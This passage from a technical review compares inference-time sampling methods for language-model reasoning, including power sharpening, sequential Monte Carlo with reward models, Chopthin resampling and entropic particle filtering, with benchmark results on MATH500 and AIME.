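The power distribution raises the probability of each line of reasoning to a power separately, even if many of them lead to the same answer. *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three lines of reasoning, each with probability 0.2, lead to answer A, and one with probability 0.4 leads to answer B. Under the base model, A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4. Squaring the four probabilities separately gives A a total of 0.12 and B a total of 0.16, so B becomes more likely than A. Marginal sharpening, which Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin proposed earlier in 2026, adds up the probabilities for each answer before raising the totals to a power.

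Wang and colleagues combine the two operations, with separate powers for reasoning and answers. Their method had the highest average accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark they tried. In their tests, Power-SMC with 16 particles scored 5 to 11 percentage points lower than ordinary sampling on two years of AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, with all three models.

A breakdown for one model, Qwen3-8B, shows where the paper's own gains came from. Ordinary sampling solved 55.6% of the AIME problems. Requiring the model to stop reasoning in time and give an answer raised this to 67.8% without any sharpening. Sharpening only the answers raised it to 77.2%. Also sharpening the reasoning slightly, with a power of 1.005, reduced it to 74.4%, and the share of problems with a correct answer among 32 candidates fell from 82.8% to 78.3%.

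Wang and colleagues then divided the 16 particles into eight "islands" of two, which resample only among themselves, so at least eight of the original particles must have descendants at the end. Accuracy returned to 77.2%, and the share of problems with a correct candidate rose to 81.7%. The islands reversed most of the loss from collapse, but the version without reasoning sharpening did equally well. In that version all the particle weights are equal, so the method reduces to 16 independent lines of reasoning followed by a weighted choice among their answers.

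### Gentler resampling

Ahmadi and colleagues (four of the five also worked on Power-SMC) change the resampling rule. Under the usual systematic resampling, a particle with weight below $1/N$ survives with probability $N$ times its weight, and all survivors then have equal weights. Low weight is a poor reason to drop a line of reasoning if the weights don't predict whether it will reach a correct answer.

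Their replacement, an existing method called Chopthin, lets weights stay unequal within limits. It splits very heavy particles into lighter copies, leaves those of medium weight unchanged and deletes some of the lightest. The light particles that survive get larger weights to make up, on average, for the ones deleted. No weight may be more than 5.8 times another. For 32 particles, this guarantees an effective sample size of at least 13 after resampling. No light particle is more likely to disappear than under the systematic rule.

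With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, the average number of different finished answers rose from 13.0 to 15.2 out of 32. Across three models and five benchmarks, the final population was more likely to include a correct answer in 13 of 15 cases. But when the program returned one particle with probability proportional to its weight, as SMC requires, accuracy rose in seven cases, fell in six and stayed the same in two. Preserving more lines of reasoning did not reliably improve the weighted draw, because the weights measure likelihood, not correctness.

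To use the extra variety, Ahmadi and colleagues merge identical texts and take a majority vote among the answers. Voting usually improved accuracy under both resampling rules, and the two changes together matched or beat Power-SMC in 14 of 15 cases. They state that the result of the vote is no longer a sample from the power distribution. Their largest gain was on GPQA with Qwen3-4B, where accuracy rose from 29.8% to 40.4%. Ordinary sampling scored 39.9%, so most of this gain recovered accuracy that Power-SMC had lost.

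Azizi and colleagues had reported the opposite for the same model and benchmark, a rise from 19.2% with ordinary sampling to 35.4% with Power-SMC. They used a different power and twice as many particles, and they counted an answer as wrong unless it contained an exact letter from A to D. Guessing a letter at random would score about 25%, so 19.2% suggests that many answers failed on format. Some of the improvement credited to sharpening may therefore come from answers following the required format more often.

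### Overconfident reward models

Collapse also occurs when SMC takes its value estimates from a process reward model, a network trained to judge partial solutions. In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested such a model on 1,000-token partial answers to 128 MATH500 problems. They completed each partial answer many times to estimate its chance of ending correctly, and the model's scores were consistently higher than these estimates.

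The scores are too high, which would be harmless if they were all too high by the same factor. But they also differ too much between particles early on, when there is little basis for telling good solutions from bad ones. Giannone and colleagues found that the resampling weights varied most in the early steps, and that runs with a larger effective sample size solved more problems.

Their formulation makes the problem worse because it multiplies the reward model's scores from all steps, whereas SMC with a twist function divides each new estimate by the previous one, so intermediate estimates cancel. Suppose two solutions both end correctly, but the reward model scores one at 0.9 and the other at 0.6 at each of ten steps. The product is 58 times larger for the first, although these scores should not affect the solutions' relative probability under the base model conditioned on correctness.

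The remedy, called entropic particle filtering, flattens the resampling probabilities when diversity falls. It divides the scores by a temperature,

$$\frac{N}{\mathrm{ESS}}\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right),$$

before exponentiating them, where $t$ is the current step and $T$ the last. If the effective sample size is an eighth of $N$ at the start, the temperature is 8. Giannone and colleagues apply this during the first half of a solution, whenever the effective sample size is at most half of $N$.

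The gains varied with model size and solution length. On 128 MATH500 problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 60.2% with ordinary particle filtering to 66.4% with the new method, but a 7-billion-parameter model solved only one more problem. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen3-1.7B scored 20.0% with ordinary filtering and 18.9% with the new method under a 4,000-token limit on solutions. With a 12,000-token limit, the scores were 26.6% and 38.9%, a gain of about four problems out of 30. Early collapse has more time to do damage in longer solutions, which may explain the difference.

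Giannone and colleagues compared entropic filtering with ordinary filtering on AIME, using 2 to 32 particles and eight combinations of model and contest year. Entropic filtering did better in all eight when the averages were weighted towards large particle counts, but worse in four when they were weighted towards small ones. These averages suggest the opposite of the paper's claim that entropic filtering helps most with few particles.

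Another variant looks one step ahead. Each particle generates a trial next step, the reward model scores it, and the program adjusts the resampling weights and discards the trial. In a comparison that accounted for the extra computation, this variant reached about the same accuracy on the 2024 AIME with a quarter to a half as many particles. The trial step roughly doubles the generation work per particle wherever the program uses it, so halving the number of particles only offsets the extra work.

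### Experiments with known true values

These benchmarks don't measure how far the output is from the target. Golowich and colleagues could measure this more directly in their prompt-switching test, where the base model and the target are the same language model under two prompts, so the exact values are known. They used the test to check whether the two quantities in their error bound for SMC, value accuracy and token-level coverage, predict the actual error.

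They made the two prompts identical so that only the accuracy of the value estimates would vary. Both prompts asked for the same short story, such as one about a dragon negotiating peace with the last human kingdom. The exact value of every prefix is then 1, so sampling from the base model alone would be exact, and any error had to come from the estimates or from the randomness of resampling. They then ran SMC with 50 misleading estimates, each favoring the start of a story in a different style, such as a news article. Over 200 runs for each estimate, with 32 particles and 64 tokens, the sampling error was clearly correlated with the KL divergence between the true and estimated distributions over prefixes. They had wanted to use the chi-squared divergence from their theorem, but the ratios it depends on varied too much to measure.

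The second test used exact values and varied the target prompt. SMC's error, now for 32 tokens, rose with the average KL divergence per token between the target and the base model. Both results agree with the theory, but the experiments didn't test how the number of particles has to grow with length, since each used a single short length.

### Finding one correct answer

In Golowich and colleagues' math experiments, the same theory no longer predicted performance. The target distribution was a small Qwen2.5 model's output conditioned on the solution being correct, and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model supplied the values. They ran SMC with 32 particles 100 times on each MATH500 problem and compared it with best-of-32, using the reward model to pick the final answer in both. SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems, and results on the 2024 and 2025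 AIME were similar.

Earlier comparisons reported only averages over whole benchmarks, which could hide many problems on which a method did worse. Isha Puri and colleagues found in 2025 that particle filtering with a reward model beat best-of-N on average. Giannone and colleagues used this method as their baseline, and it beat best-of-N in all eight of their AIME averages over population sizes, by between 0.2 and 6.2 percentage points. With solutions of up to 12,000 tokens, best-of-N was ahead by 28.8% to 26.6%. Both methods produce the same number of answers in these comparisons, so they generate roughly equal amounts of text, but particle filtering also has to run the reward model on incomplete answers.

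Golowich and colleagues then varied how sharply the reward model separates good from bad partial solutions, and estimated the chi-squared divergence for ten problems. Accuracy, the chance that a randomly chosen final particle was correct, was often higher when the divergence was larger, although their bound suggests the opposite.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that 10% of the base model's prefixes at some length lead to a correct solution by algebra, 10% to a correct solution by geometry and 80% to a wrong one. The target gives half its probability to each correct method. Compare two estimates:

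| Value estimate for algebra / geometry / wrong prefixes | Chi-squared divergence | Weight on prefixes that end correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 1 / 0.001 / 0.001 | 250 | 99% |

The second estimate almost eliminates a method that should supply half of all answers, so it is a much worse guide to sampling. But a program that only has to solve the problem does much better with it. Golowich and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in their experiment, and suggest that a theory for such tasks should require the output to cover only part of the target.

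For this target, sampling accuracy guarantees task accuracy, because every answer from the target is correct. A method that is wrong 40% of the time has an output distribution at a total variation distance of at least 0.4 from the target. The reverse doesn't hold, because a method can be right every time by always returning the same correct solution. For the power distribution, neither kind of accuracy guarantees the other, since an exact sample can be wrong.

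Exponential cost is also rarely the main obstacle on benchmarks like MATH500. If the base model solves a problem 5% of the time, the KL divergence of its correct solutions from its ordinary output is 3 nats, and whole-answer rejection needs 20 draws on average. Among 32 independent answers, at least one is correct 81% of the time. Best-of-32 then fails mostly when the reward model picks a wrong answer, so another method can outperform it without reducing the exponential cost of sampling.
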